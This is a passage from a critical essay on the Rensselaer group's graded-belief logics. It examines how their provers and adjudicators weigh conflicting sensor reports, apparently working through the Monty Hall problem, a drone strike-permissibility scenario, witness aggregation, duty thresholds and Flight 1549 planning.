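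The input is a knowledge base and a question. In the drone scenario, the knowledge base contained what each sensor had perceived and some general rules, such as how much weight to give each sensor. The output was a belief with a level, in that case "there is a threat" at level 1, along with the argument for it. IDCEC's rules largely determine what any such program has to do in between:

1. Turn percepts into beliefs at level 4 and reports into beliefs at level 1, and carry forward earlier beliefs that nothing refutes.
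2. Remove the levels and look for a proof of φ and a proof of ¬φ.
3. Check that the premises of each proof are consistent, and give its conclusion the level of its weakest premise.
4. If both proofs exist, accept the one with the higher level. Giancola and colleagues call this adjudicating clashes "in favor of higher likelihood".

The first proof a program finds may not be the strongest. Suppose a passer-by tells a robot that a bridge is closed, and the robot also sees a barrier across it and finds it evident that a barrier means the bridge is closed. A search that stopped at the passer-by's report would assign level 1 to "the bridge is closed", and a level-2 argument that the bridge is open would wrongly defeat it.

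Under the minimum rule, a proof is only as strong as its weakest premise. To find out whether φ has a proof at level 4 or above, a program can therefore set aside every belief below level 4, ignore the levels of the rest and look for an ordinary proof. If it starts at level 5 and works down, the first proof it finds is the strongest, and covering the positive levels takes at most five searches. This shortcut doesn't work with probabilities, because a proof with two fairly likely premises can be stronger than one with fifty very likely ones.

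### The Monty Hall problem

Bringsjord and colleagues demonstrate ShadowAdjudicator on the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant chooses one of three doors. One door has a million dollars behind it, and the other two each have a donkey. The host, Monty, knows where the money is. He opens a door that the contestant didn't choose, reveals a donkey and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles the chance of winning, although most people say there is no reason to switch, and many mathematicians have insisted on this too.

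Assume the contestant chose Door 1.

| Prize | Door Monty opens | Staying | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 2 or 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | 3 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | 2 | Loses | Wins |

For each of the six combinations of prize location and policy, ShadowAdjudicator searched for a proof that the contestant wins. It found three proofs, two for switching and one for staying. Counting the cases gives a 2/3 chance of winning by switching and a 1/3 chance by staying.

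The conclusion that the contestant should switch gets level 4, since it depends on perception. The rival argument is that only two doors remain once Monty has opened one, so each has a 1/2 chance of hiding the prize and switching is pointless. People usually assert the step to 1/2 without giving a reason, so it counts at best as testimony, at level 1, and the argument for switching defeats the rival.

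This verdict is right, but the levels contribute little to it. The 2/3 comes from counting cases, which a program could do without any levels. Level 4 applies to the claim that switching is the better policy, not to the claim that the contestant will win by switching, and none of the rules that Bringsjord and colleagues publish converts a chance of 2/3 into a level. The levels reflect where the premises came from. If a robot had only heard a statistician say that switching is better, without working through the cases itself, it would hold the correct answer at level 1, the same level as the crowd's wrong answer.

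A bad argument can also start from good observations. Someone might wrongly conclude that switching has a 1/2 chance of winning by treating four outcomes as equally likely: the prize is behind Door 1 and Monty opens Door 2, the prize is behind Door 1 and Monty opens Door 3, and the two outcomes in which the prize is elsewhere. Switching wins in the last two, but those have a chance of 1/3 each, while the first two have a chance of 1/6 each. This argument relies on the same percepts as the correct one, so its level depends on the level the designer gives the false premise that the outcomes are equally likely.

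Bringsjord and colleagues discuss another persuasive argument for staying, which compares the doors to three evenly matched horses. If you bet on one horse and another goes lame, your chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and you gain nothing by moving your bet to the third. They reject the comparison because nothing in the race corresponds to what Monty knows. I find no fault with that diagnosis, but it comes from examining the argument's content, and a level would not have revealed it.

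This proof relies more on DCEC's own operators. To prove that switching wins when the prize is behind Door 2, the program needs the premises that Monty knows where the prize is, has perceived the contestant's choice and never reveals the prize. It follows that he must open Door 3. This step would rightly fail if Monty opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a donkey, because switching and staying would then be equally good. The two games would be hard to distinguish in a logic that can't express what Monty knows.

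### Proving that there is no proof

The count for staying treats a failed search for a proof that staying wins as a loss. This is safe with three doors, because a program can also prove directly that staying loses when the prize is behind Door 2 or 3. In general, though, failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

Alonzo Church proved that first-order logic is undecidable, which was already a problem for system S's distance clause. A systematic search will eventually find any proof that exists, but if there is none, it may run forever. ShadowProver's published algorithm assumes a first-order prover that always returns either a proof or "fail". No real prover can do this for every problem, so a working version needs a time limit on each call. Without one, the algorithm might never reach its modal rules.

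For DCEC this mainly means that a robot will miss some conclusions. IDCEC has a further problem, because two of its rules require that something *cannot* be proved. An earlier belief persists only if the knowledge base does not prove that the agent no longer holds it, and an agent may combine several beliefs only if they do not prove a contradiction. Both rules apply only when no such proof exists, and in that case the search for one may never end.

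This also affects the checking of finished proofs, one of the main attractions of the group's approach. Bringsjord and colleagues want non-deductive rules to be as mechanically checkable as deductive ones, and describe a correctly applied rule of either kind as "watertight". A checker can confirm a step of ordinary deduction from its premises and conclusion. To confirm that a belief persists, it would have to establish that no refutation follows from the knowledge base, and no checker can do that in every case. It could sometimes do so by finding a small imaginary situation in which the whole knowledge base is true and the refutation false. But this method needs an account of when a formula is true in a situation, and the group defines its modal operators only by their inference rules.

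The persistence rule can also make the result depend on the order of reasoning. Suppose a robot finds it evident at noon that each of doors A and B is locked, and the designer has written both beliefs without a time. Five minutes later it perceives that one of the doors is open, but not which. Assume, as the rule seems to require, that an agent holds each proposition at only one level. If the program first carries forward the belief about door A, it can infer that door B is open and drop the belief that B is locked. If it starts with door B, it concludes that door A is open. If it checks each old belief without considering the other, it keeps both, and the robot believes that both doors are locked and that one of them is open.

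### Working to a time limit

Bringsjord and colleagues accept that their problems are undecidable in general, but say that they engineer for particular cases. They appeal to Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or settling for a solution that is good enough, and stop any search that exceeds a preset time. No search in their three case studies (Monty Hall, PERI.2 and the drones) came near the limit or took more than three seconds on an Apple laptop.

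This reply is reasonable, since programmers use first-order provers productively despite Church's theorem, and a robot doesn't have to answer every possible question. But the case studies are small. Monty Hall has three doors, and Meta-Forms has nine pieces and nine squares, so a program could in principle solve either by checking every arrangement. These puzzles give little indication of how a robot with thousands of beliefs about a city street would perform. Three seconds may also be too long on a street, since a car at 44 miles an hour covers about 59 metres in that time.

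Benchmarks would help answer this. Govindarajulu and colleagues explain that they couldn't compare ShadowProver directly with other modal provers because no similar system existed for DCEC. They planned to isolate fragments that would allow a comparison. The group does not appear to have published figures showing how either program's running time grows with the size of the knowledge base.

Bringsjord and colleagues also question the common view that a more expressive logic must be harder to compute with. They cite Kurt Gödel's theorem that some statements of arithmetic have enormously shorter proofs in second-order logic, which can generalise about properties, than in first-order logic. A shorter proof is quicker to check but not necessarily quicker to find, because a richer language also gives the program many more formulae to try at each step.

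The effect of a time limit on a robot's proof search depends on which rule it interrupts. When PERI.2 can't find a proof of where a piece goes, it leaves the piece alone, and it would do the same if the search ran out of time. With the persistence rule, running out of time could make a robot less cautious. For example, a delivery robot might have seen an empty cycle lane a moment ago and have half a second to decide whether to cross. It has since seen a cyclist's reflection in a shop window, and from this and the window's position it could prove that the lane is no longer clear, but finding the proof would take 0.8 seconds. If the program treats the unfinished search as a failed one, "the lane is clear" stays at level 4 and the robot crosses, whereas with a faster processor it would have found the proof in time and waited.

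In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggested an approximate algorithm that selectively discards beliefs from a large knowledge base, and they expected it to be more useful than their exact one. It would carry the same risk. Ignoring premises in ordinary deduction can only lose conclusions, but under the persistence rule it can add them, because the program may discard the belief that would have refuted an old belief.

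Pollock built OSCAR on a similar plan, with a defeasible reasoner on top of a first-order one. But OSCAR's conclusions are always provisional, so it can draw them without first establishing that no refutation exists. IDCEC with a time limit behaves in much the same way, although its rules describe a completed search. A designer could mark every belief whose check ran out of time, and require a finished check before the robot does anything it can't undo. The robot at the cycle lane would then wait, sometimes even when the lane was clear.

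## Deciding between conflicting reports from several agents

A robot that has found one proof of φ and another of ¬φ can compare their levels. When the evidence comes from several machines, something must first turn all their reports into a single graded belief. The Rensselaer group uses an adjudicator, an agent that receives the other agents' reports and decides what to believe and how strongly. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues had the adjudicator count how many agents believed each claim, while in 2024, Bringsjord and colleagues gave each kind of sensor a weight instead. The two methods are easy to compare because both papers use nearly the same story, about robots inspecting a building that may hold terrorists.

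### Counting believers

In System S, how reasonable a belief was depended on one agent's own probabilities and proofs, whereas the 2021 method uses what other agents believe. All else being equal, the adjudicator finds φ more reasonable than ψ if it believes more agents believe φ than ψ. It compares believing with withholding in the same way, by counting the agents that do each.

This gives four levels, two of which swap the order they had in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system.

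| Level | 2017 condition | 2021 condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholding is not more reasonable than believing | At least one other agent believes φ |
| 2 | Believing is more reasonable than disbelieving | Level 1, and believing is more reasonable than withholding |
| 3 | Believing is more reasonable than withholding | Level 2, and believing is more reasonable than disbelieving |
| 4 | Only certainties are more reasonable to believe | Every agent believes φ |
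| 5 | Nothing is more reasonable to believe | (none) |

The swap matters when agents disagree. If two robots report that a bridge is safe, three report that it isn't, and none withholds judgment, the 2021 conditions give "The bridge is safe" level 2 because believers outnumber withholders, even though most of the robots deny it. The 2017 order gives it level 1. If the three opponents instead can't tell whether the bridge is safe, the 2021 conditions give the claim level 1 and the 2017 order gives it level 2. The older order seems better here, since three robots that can't tell are a weaker reason for doubt than three that say no. Bringsjord and colleagues don't explain the change.

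The formal definition also fails to compare how many agents hold each belief. It makes believing φ at least as reasonable as believing ψ when, for every agent that believes ψ, there is an agent that believes φ. If one drone believes that a building is occupied and nine believe that it is empty, the same drone can serve as the match for all nine. Each belief is then at least as reasonable as the other. To compare the numbers, the definition would have to require a different believer of φ for each believer of ψ, plus at least one more for φ to be strictly more reasonable. The rest of this section assumes that correction.

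### When a strike is permissible

In the 2021 scenario, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians. There may also be civilians inside. The squad wants to know whether it may destroy the building, and its adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, which permits an action with good and bad effects if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not wrong in itself.
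2. Its net good is greater than some positive threshold γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects.
4. The agent intends none of the bad effects.
5. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

Bringsjord and colleagues set four of these conditions aside. Condition 1 is settled because blowing up a structure, unlike using a biological weapon, isn't generally forbidden in itself. Conditions 3 and 4 depend on the state of mind of whoever acts, and prior knowledge of cause and effect can settle condition 5. Only condition 2 depends on who is in the building.

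The formula for net good uses the fluents of the event calculus, the states of affairs that an action can start or end. Let μ(f, y) be the value of fluent f at moment y, and let H be a horizon, the last moment that counts. An action at moment t meets condition 2 if

Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) over the fluents it starts − Σ μ(f, y) over the fluents it ends ] > γ

Suppose the horizon is three moments after the strike and γ is 5. The strike starts "the building is in ruins", worth −1 at each moment, and ends "attackers are preparing a bomb", worth −4 at each moment. Ending something bad counts as a gain, so the net good is −1 + 4 = 3 per moment, or 9 in total. This exceeds γ, so the strike passes. If the strike also starts "two civilians are dead", worth −10 at each moment, the total falls to −21 and the strike fails. With a horizon of one moment, the strike fails even if it kills no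 civilians, because the total is only 3.

The scenario assigns the totals directly instead of computing this sum. The total is γ if there are attackers and no civilians, 0 if there are neither, and −γ if there are any civilians. Taken literally, these values make every strike impermissible, because the total must be greater than γ and never is. Bringsjord and colleagues presumably meant "at least γ", or a larger value for the first case.

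### Four reports about a hospital

The adjudicator needs to form a belief about condition 2, that destroying the building would do enough net good. It receives four reports.

First, a high-altitude drone scans the building and detects nobody. The drone knows that it is state of the art for this kind of scan, so it concludes that the building is empty. Destroying an empty building would not prevent an attack, so the adjudicator counts the drone's conclusion as a belief that condition 2 fails.

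The low-altitude drone with the software bug then reports that a person in a doorway is both inside and not inside. The adjudicator sensibly uses background information to treat this contradiction as withholding judgement on condition 2.

The wall-penetrating radar then mistakenly reports two people assembling a weapon. The radar agent concludes that they are planning an attack and are therefore not civilians, so condition 2 holds.

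Finally, the repaired low drone sees the civilians and their car engine. Condition 2 fails again, this time because a strike would kill innocent people.

The table lists the strength that Bringsjord and colleagues give for the adjudicator's belief that condition 2 fails, followed by the strength that each ordering of the levels would imply.

| After the report from | Agents for "fails" / withholding / for "holds" | Level given | 2021 conditions | 2017 order |
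|---|---|---|---|---|
| High drone | 1 / 0 / 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty low drone | 1 / 1 / 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Radar | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repaired low drone | 2 / 0 / 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The adjudicator ends at level 3, and the doctrine does not permit the strike. The second row fits only the 2017 order of the levels. One believer and one withholder tie, so under the 2021 conditions the belief never gets past level 1. The run therefore seems to use the 2017 order, despite the new definitions.

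The first row also depends on how the adjudicator treats agents that haven't reported yet. If it counted them as withholding, they would outnumber the high drone and keep the belief at level 1. If it ignored them entirely, every agent would agree and the level would be 4. To get level 3, the adjudicator has to leave them out when it counts withholders but include them when it checks whether every agent agrees.

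After the radar's report, "condition 2 holds" and "condition 2 fails" are both at level 1. If the squad had needed an answer then, the count would not have provided one, although permission could still have been withheld under the doctrine because nobody had established condition 2.

ShadowProver took between 2.9 and 3.8 seconds per report to work through the adjudicator's reasoning about what each agent believes. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that they implemented only part of the ethical reasoning, and they had not yet built the system into a robot.

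### The right verdict for a bad reason

By the end, the radar and the repaired drone have both detected people in the building. Their reports differ on who these people are, but both contradict the high drone's belief that the building is empty. The high drone's vote still decides the outcome, because without it there is one agent on each side and both answers are at level 1.

The count doesn't capture this, because it includes only each agent's final verdict on condition 2. The high drone's reason for rejecting the condition is that nobody is there, and the repaired drone's reason is that civilians are there. These are very different situations for anyone deciding whether to fire, but the two rejections count as votes for the same conclusion.

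Counting votes on the underlying facts doesn't solve the problem:

| Question | High drone | Radar | Repaired low drone | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anybody inside? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are there attackers inside? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Are there civilians inside? | No | No | Yes | No |

A majority vote would lead the adjudicator to believe that somebody in the building is neither an attacker nor a civilian. The scenario allows no such person, so the adjudicator's beliefs would be inconsistent even though each of the three agents is consistent.

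Researchers on judgment aggregation, the study of how to combine many people's opinions into one, have proved that any voting rule meeting certain reasonable conditions will sometimes run into trouble of this kind. Bringsjord and colleagues expected critics to raise these results, along with Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem about preferences. Arrow proved, roughly, that if a method turns individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking and satisfies a short list of fair-sounding conditions, one individual must be a "dictator" whose preferences always prevail.

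One of their replies is that the adjudicator is something like a dictator or, as they prefer to call it, a "philosopher king". This doesn't seem to help, because Arrow's dictator is one of the voters and gets their way whatever the others want. The adjudicator has no vote here and depends on what the others report, so it is closer to the voting method than to any voter.

Bringsjord and colleagues' better reply is that the agents do more than vote. Each has to give a logically valid argument for its claim, and the adjudicator can disregard a claim if another agent has a stronger argument against it. An adjudicator that worked this way could examine the high drone's argument, find the false premise that nobody is inside, and reject the conclusion. They say this is what happens in their scenario. But the reasonableness relation that produces the levels depends only on which agents believe what,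 not on their arguments.

Munir's *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) tries to replace the vote with a search for consistency. It uses a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers judge who was in the wrong. A neural network extracts the elements of the strangers' judgements, and Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, searches for the verdict most consistent with the conflicting testimony. The system's verdicts differed from the most popular ones 62 per cent of the time, and independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86 per cent of the time.

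Applied to the hospital, a search like this would remove the discredited vote. Each agent would state whether anybody is inside and, if so, who they are, and the program would reject as few statements as possible. Concluding that the building is empty would require rejecting four statements. Concluding that the people are attackers, or that they are civilians, would require rejecting only two, the high drone's and one other. The program would correctly conclude that somebody is inside, but it would still have to choose between the radar and the camera.

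Bringsjord and colleagues also answer a broader objection to machine ethics, that morality requires emotions or consciousness. They argue that logic can capture the structure of both in a machine that has neither, and they accept the label of moral "zombies" for their agents if it applies.

### A dust storm in a grid world

The 2024 version changes what counts as a report. Bringsjord and colleagues run each scouting robot on ARCADIA, a computer model of human attention and perception. ARCADIA's many components work in parallel. On each cycle, it selects one item, such as a change in the field of view, as the focus of attention and sends it back to all the components. In this simulation, the adjudicator's movement commands take priority. A scout sends a message about an object only after its visual components have built a full representation of the object and its attention has settled there.

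The setting is Minigrid, a simple virtual world of square tiles. Walls block the cameras but not the radar, and an opening represents a garage where two men are working on an unknown device. The scouts can perceive and communicate, but only the adjudicator has the full calculus. After each round, the adjudicator works out how strongly to believe there is a threat, using the eleven levels from −5 to 5.

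| Round | What happens | Belief that there is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The high drone flies past and perceives only the building | 0, counterbalanced |
| 2 | The low drone approaches, but dust blocks its view before it can make out the device | 0, counterbalanced |
| 3 | The radar detects two men around the device | 1, more likely than not |
| 4 | The dust clears, and the low drone sees that the device is a car engine | −2, unlikely |

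This clearly improves on the hospital run in one respect, because the high drone no longer concludes that nobody is there just because it sees nobody. It reports a wall, which the adjudicator treats as no evidence either way. Similarly, when the dust rises, the low drone's attention moves to the cloud, so it sends no half-formed guess about the men.

Without the high drone's vote, a simple count would be tied between the radar and the low drone, so the adjudicator needs another way to choose. Bringsjord and colleagues supply one as background knowledge.

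### The weighting rule by hand

Let h, r and l be the levels at which the high drone, the radar and the low drone believe φ. The adjudicator then believes φ at level

max(h × ¼, r × ¼, l × ½)

As before, perceiving φ gives level 4, perceiving neither φ nor ¬φ gives level 0, and negating a statement flips the sign of its level.

In round 3, the radar perceives a threat and the drones perceive nothing relevant. "There is a threat" gets max(0, 4 × ¼, 0) = 1, as in the simulation. (The printed knowledge base has the radar perceiving that there is *no* threat, which must be a slip.)

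In round 4, the low drone perceives that there is no threat. The rule gives "there is no threat" a level of max(0, −4 × ¼, 4 × ½) = max(0, −1, 2) = 2. Level 2 for "there is no threat" is equivalent to level −2 for "there is a threat", which again matches the simulation.

But the rule applies to any φ, so the adjudicator can also apply it to "there is a threat". The radar's level is then 4 and the low drone's is −4, which gives max(0, 4 × ¼, −4 × ½) = max(0, 1, −2) = 1. The same reports therefore make a threat both unlikely and more likely than not.

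The problem comes from taking the maximum of positive and negative numbers. This favours whichever statement one asks about, because a strong belief against the statement becomes a large negative number, and any small positive number exceeds it. Even in round 3, asking about "there is no threat" gives max(0, −1, 0) = 0, which is equivalent to a threat at level 0, not level 1.

The adjudicator needs a further rule for choosing between the results, and the obvious one is to keep the result furthest from 0. This gives 1 in round 3 and −2 in round 4, and it fits the group's general principle that stronger arguments defeat weaker ones. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that the low drone's camera overrides the radar, so they probably intended a rule like this, but the printed formula doesn't apply it.

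### Who sets the weights?

The weights determine the outcome. If the designer gave the radar a weight of ½ and the low drone a weight of ¼, the radar's evidence for a threat would count as 2 and the low drone's evidence against it as 1. The adjudicator would then report that a threat was likely, even though the percepts were the same.

The camera is the better instrument for identifying the device, because it can tell an engine from a bomb, while the radar detects only shapes through a wall. But the radar is better for checking whether somebody is standing behind a wall, and the rule would still give it half the camera's weight. A designer would need different weights for different questions, and probably for different conditions too, since a camera is less reliable in thinning dust than in clear air.

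The weights also limit how strongly the adjudicator can believe something. A percept has level 4, and the largest weight is ½, so nothing these scouts perceive can lead to a belief above level 2. If the squad's policy required a threat to be beyond reasonable doubt, which is level 3, no set of their reports could meet it. Someone who chose the weights without thinking about the policy could make it impossible to satisfy, or much too easy.

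Multiplying the levels also ties the weights to one numbering of the scale. On the thirteen-level scale the group used in 2022, "evident" is level 5, so the radar's percept would come out at 1¼ and the camera's at 2½, neither of which is a level on that scale.

The designer could instead cap the level of belief each sensor can support, which needs no arithmetic. The radar would never support a belief above "more likely than not", and the low drone would never support one above "likely". In the simulation, these caps give the same results as the fractions, and an officer could understand and dispute them more easily. The designer still has to judge how far to trust each sensor, but can at least express that judgement in words that have a meaning on the scale.

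One objection in the 2021 paper is that the system's knowledge seems to appear "as if by magic", because people write it by hand. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that they plan to connect their reasoners to existing databases of knowledge, and that automated reasoning might generate new knowledge from percepts. Either could help the adjudicator learn what a car engine looks like. But somebody has to test the radar to find the rate at which it mistakes an engine for a weapon.

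### Witnesses who agree

Neither method handles agreement well. Suppose three witnesses each tell a robot that a bridge has collapsed. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the bridge has collapsed, and their mistakes are independent. Before hearing them, the robot gives the collapse a probability of 50 per cent.

A witness of this kind reports a collapse with probability 0.6 if there has been one and 0.4 if there hasn't, so each report multiplies the odds of a collapse by 1.5. Starting from even odds, three reports raise them to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 to 1, a probability of about 77 per cent.

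| Witnesses, all agreeing | Probability that they are right | Level by the IDCEC testimony rule | Level by the 2021 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 77% | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 88% | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 98% | 1 | 4 |

Under IDCEC's testimony and minimum rules, the robot's belief stays at level 1 however many witnesses agree. The weighting rule has the same limitation because it takes the maximum, and the maximum of ten equal numbers is that same number. If ten radars all detected a bomb, the adjudicator would still believe in it only at "more likely than not", and a single low-flying drone could outweigh all ten.

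The 2021 count goes to the other extreme. Even a single witness is enough for level 4 if the witnesses are the only agents, because then every agent agrees.

A single dissenter changes the level, but not in proportion to the evidence. Nine witnesses against one give level 3, and so do two against one or 101 against 100. If each witness is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority's claim has a probability of about 96 per cent with nine against one, but 60 per cent in the other two cases. For equally reliable, independent witnesses, the strength of the evidence depends on how many more there are on one side than on the other, whereas the 2021 levels reflect only that one side is larger.

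Both approaches can give the wrong answer when witnesses aren't equally reliable. Suppose that three of the 60 per cent witnesses report a collapse and an engineer who is right 95 per cent of the time reports that the bridge is standing. The engineer's report favours a standing bridge by 19 to 1, and the other three together favour a collapse by about 3.4 to 1, so the robot should believe the engineer. With a head count, it would believe the three. If it always believed the most reliable source, it would get this case right, but it would still believe the engineer however many of the other witnesses disagreed with her, even though eight are enough to outweigh her report (1.5⁸ is about 26).

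### Witnesses who copy

All these calculations assume that the witnesses are independent, which is a strong assumption for robots on a network. Bringsjord and colleagues describe an adjudicator whose informants may have received their information from other agents.

Suppose one scout reports that the bridge has collapsed, and two more robots believe the scout and repeat the report. A fourth robot checks the bridge independently and reports that it is standing. The scout and the fourth robot are each right 60 per cent of the time, so their reports cancel out and the probability of a collapse is back to 50 per cent. The adjudicator, however, counts three believers against one and puts the collapse at level 3. Anyone could mislead the adjudicator by connecting more machines that repeat the same claim.

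Under IDCEC's testimony rule, a tenth witness has no effect, whether that witness is independent or a copy, so repetition can't raise a belief above level 1. This may well be the safer policy for a robot that can't tell where its reports came from, but it also makes the robot ignore real corroboration.

A better adjudicator would count original observations rather than the agents that relay them. The Rensselaer calculi are well suited to this because their operators for perceiving and telling can be nested. One formula can record that the scout perceived a collapse and told the second robot, which told the adjudicator. If every agent had to submit an argument, as Bringsjord and colleagues intend, the adjudicator could trace the three reports of a collapse to one observation and count it once.

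The testimony rule would have to change first, because it gives more influence to robots that don't name their sources, and the adjudicator needs those names to detect copying.

Tracing arguments also wouldn't reveal every shared error. Two radars of the same model could both scan the hospital and mistake the engine for a weapon. Their arguments would start from separate percepts but go wrong for the same reason. To discount the second report, the adjudicator would need a premise that the radars share a design and a rule for how much less weight to give their agreement.

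## From graded beliefs to obligations and plans

An adjudicator that finds a threat "unlikely" still has to decide what to do about it. The obligation schema in DCEC takes an agent from belief to intention, but it uses the all-or-nothing belief operator B. Before a robot can use the schema with graded beliefs, someone has to decide how strongly the robot must believe φ, the condition of a duty, for that duty to apply.

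### How strong a belief should trigger a duty?

The group does not appear to have set a level. The rules for graded belief that Bringsjord and colleagues published in 2024 cover perception, testimony, persistence and deduction, but not duties.

No single minimum level of belief works well. If any positive level is enough, a passer-by who says that there are only attackers in the hospital can make the robot intend to destroy it, because testimony gives level 1. If only level 5 is enough, no duty that depends on the state of the world ever applies, because perception gives level 4 and level 5 is reserved for mathematics. A minimum of level 4 lets the robot act on what it sees, even through a bad camera, but not on most rules of thumb. In the driving example, the belief that the other driver will go through the red light has level 3, so a car with a duty to wait in that case would drive on.

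The right level depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose acting when φ is false causes a loss of c, and failing to act when φ is true causes a loss of b. If φ has probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)c from acting and pb from not acting. Acting is therefore better when p is greater than c / (b + c).

| Duty | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Act if p is above |
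|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if a pedestrian is in the lane | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Destroy the building if only attackers are inside | 990 | 10 | 99% |

With these costs, the car should brake even if it finds it unlikely that a pedestrian is there. The schema can't express this duty, because it requires the agent to believe the condition. A designer could change the condition to "the car does not find it overwhelmingly unlikely that a pedestrian is in the lane", but the duty would then depend on what the car believes about its own beliefs.

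Courts use different standards of proof for different consequences. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims need only be more likely than not. A designer could similarly give each duty its own minimum level of belief, but would have to defend each choice.

The agent must also believe that it has the duty, and this belief also has a level. If an operator tells the robot about a duty, the testimony rule gives the robot's belief level 1. A robot that required level 2 for both beliefs would ignore every duty it learned this way. The designer would have to write duties directly into the knowledge base or make the robot trust an operator's word more than a stranger's.

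Finally, the resulting intention has no level. A robot whose belief only just meets the minimum intends to act as firmly as one that is certain. If two duties conflict, the robot can't tell from its intentions which duty has better evidence. Giving the intention the level of its weakest premise would solve this, but the robot might then put a well-supported trivial duty ahead of a less well-supported duty to save a life.

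### Landing in the Hudson

Likelihood levels can also help an agent choose how to fulfil an obligation it already has. RAIR Lab's *Publication List* includes two papers on this by Michael Giancola, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Carlos Varela: *Ethical Reasoning for Autonomous Agents Under Uncertainty* (2020) and *Making Maximally Ethical Decisions via Cognitive Likelihood and Formal Planning* (2022). The agent in these papers starts with an obligation and a set of beliefs that may contradict one another, and looks for the actions most likely to satisfy the obligation.

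The case study is US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 that hit a flock of geese in January 2009, soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger could try to glide back to LaGuardia, glide to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, or ditch in the Hudson River. He chose the river, and all 155 people on board survived. The artificial agent in the study also uses reasoning to choose the Hudson, which takes some creativity because a river is not a designated landing site. The study combines arguments about uncertain beliefs with a planner called Spectra.

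The rules that Bringsjord and colleagues published in 2024 determine only some of the levels such an agent would need:

| Premise | Where it comes from | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's height, speed and position | Perception | 4 |
| There is a long, open stretch of river ahead | Perception | 4 |
| A runway at LaGuardia is free | The air traffic controller | 1 |
| The aircraft can glide that far | A generalisation or calculation | Supplied by hand |
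| People can survive a controlled ditching | A generalisation | Supplied by hand |

The argument for LaGuardia can't rise above level 1, because it relies on the controller's word. The argument for the river has whatever level the designer gives to surviving a ditching, up to 4. Even if that level is only 2, the agent chooses the river. This is the right choice, but the agent's reason for it is bad, because the same reason would make it ditch a plane with plenty of height to reach the airport if the controller's word were the only evidence that the runway was free.

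The evidence from the accident investigation supports Sullenberger's choice, though not overwhelmingly. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that tests showed he could have made it back to LaGuardia. Airbus agreed that a return was technically feasible but said the pilots had made the right decision. In the National Transportation Safety Board's simulations, pilots who knew what was about to happen and turned immediately reached LaGuardia in 7 of 13 attempts and Teterboro in 1 of 2. Another run included a 35-second delay to allow for the time a real crew needs to recognise the problem and choose a response, and it ended in a crash. The Board concluded that ditching gave the people on board the best chance of survival.

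The delay matters for an agent that plans by searching for proofs. In another simulation, an automated flight planner could get the aircraft to LaGuardia only if the approach began within about sixteen seconds of the bird strike. An agent that took twenty seconds to plan might produce a valid proof that the aircraft could reach the runway from a position it had already left. To avoid this, the agent would have to predict where the aircraft would be when the search ended and plan from there.

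Before the accident, a designer would also have had little information for choosing a level for the claim about ditching. According to findings published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2025), the captain's choice of flap setting was reasonable, and the guidance then available on forced landings of large aircraft without power was limited.

### Planning with facts and planning with proofs

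Most automated planners build on STRIPS, a representation from 1971. A STRIPS state is a set of facts, and anything missing from the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. If the current state s contains all the preconditions, the next state is

(s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

For example, a hospital robot might have the action "carry the medicine to the ward". Its preconditions are that the robot is in the pharmacy and has the medicine. The action deletes "the robot is in the pharmacy" and adds "the robot is on the ward". The planner looks for a sequence of actions that produces a state containing the goal.

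Classical STRIPS cannot record that one of two facts is true without recording which. Rozek and Bringsjord (2024), in *Spectra*, therefore replace the set of facts with a set of logical formulae. A theorem prover checks whether an action's preconditions follow from these formulae and whether the goal follows from them. In one example, an agent knows that one of two combinations opens a safe, but not which. After the agent tries both, the prover can show by cases that the safe is open.

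Goals can include beliefs too. In another example, agent a wants to tell b a secret without c learning it, and all three start in the same room. Spectra found one plan in which a and b move to the other room and another in which c moves there.

Planning with formulae is dangerous if the agent's beliefs conflict. Every formula follows from a contradictory starting state, including the goal. If the agent on Flight 1549 believed both that it could reach LaGuardia and that it couldn't, and the planner took both as facts, the planner could conclude that everyone was already safe and that the best plan was to do nothing. Rozek and Bringsjord warn designers to keep the starting state consistent, so for now an agent with conflicting beliefs has to settle the conflict before it starts to plan. They leave for future work the use of inductive reasoning to adjudicate competing arguments during planning.

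Actions with unknown effects cause a subtler problem. Rozek and Bringsjord describe three lockers, A, B and C, and a button that switches A between locked and unlocked. The agent knows that B is locked and that exactly one of A and C is locked. If the formulae don't mention times, the button's effects are "if A is locked, A is not locked" and "if A is not locked, A is locked", which contradict each other.

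The solution uses IDCEC with two rules. If the agent believes at one moment that A is locked, it believes at the next that A is open, and vice versa. But the agent believes neither that A is locked nor that A is open, so neither rule applies and IDCEC's persistence rule carries the agent's old belief forward. After pressing the button, the agent still believes that exactly one of A and C is locked, although either both are locked or neither is.

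Adding times to the facts themselves would fix this. "A is locked at moment 1 if and only if it was not locked at moment 0" is not a contradiction, and a prover can use it to work out both cases correctly.

### Levels for single facts

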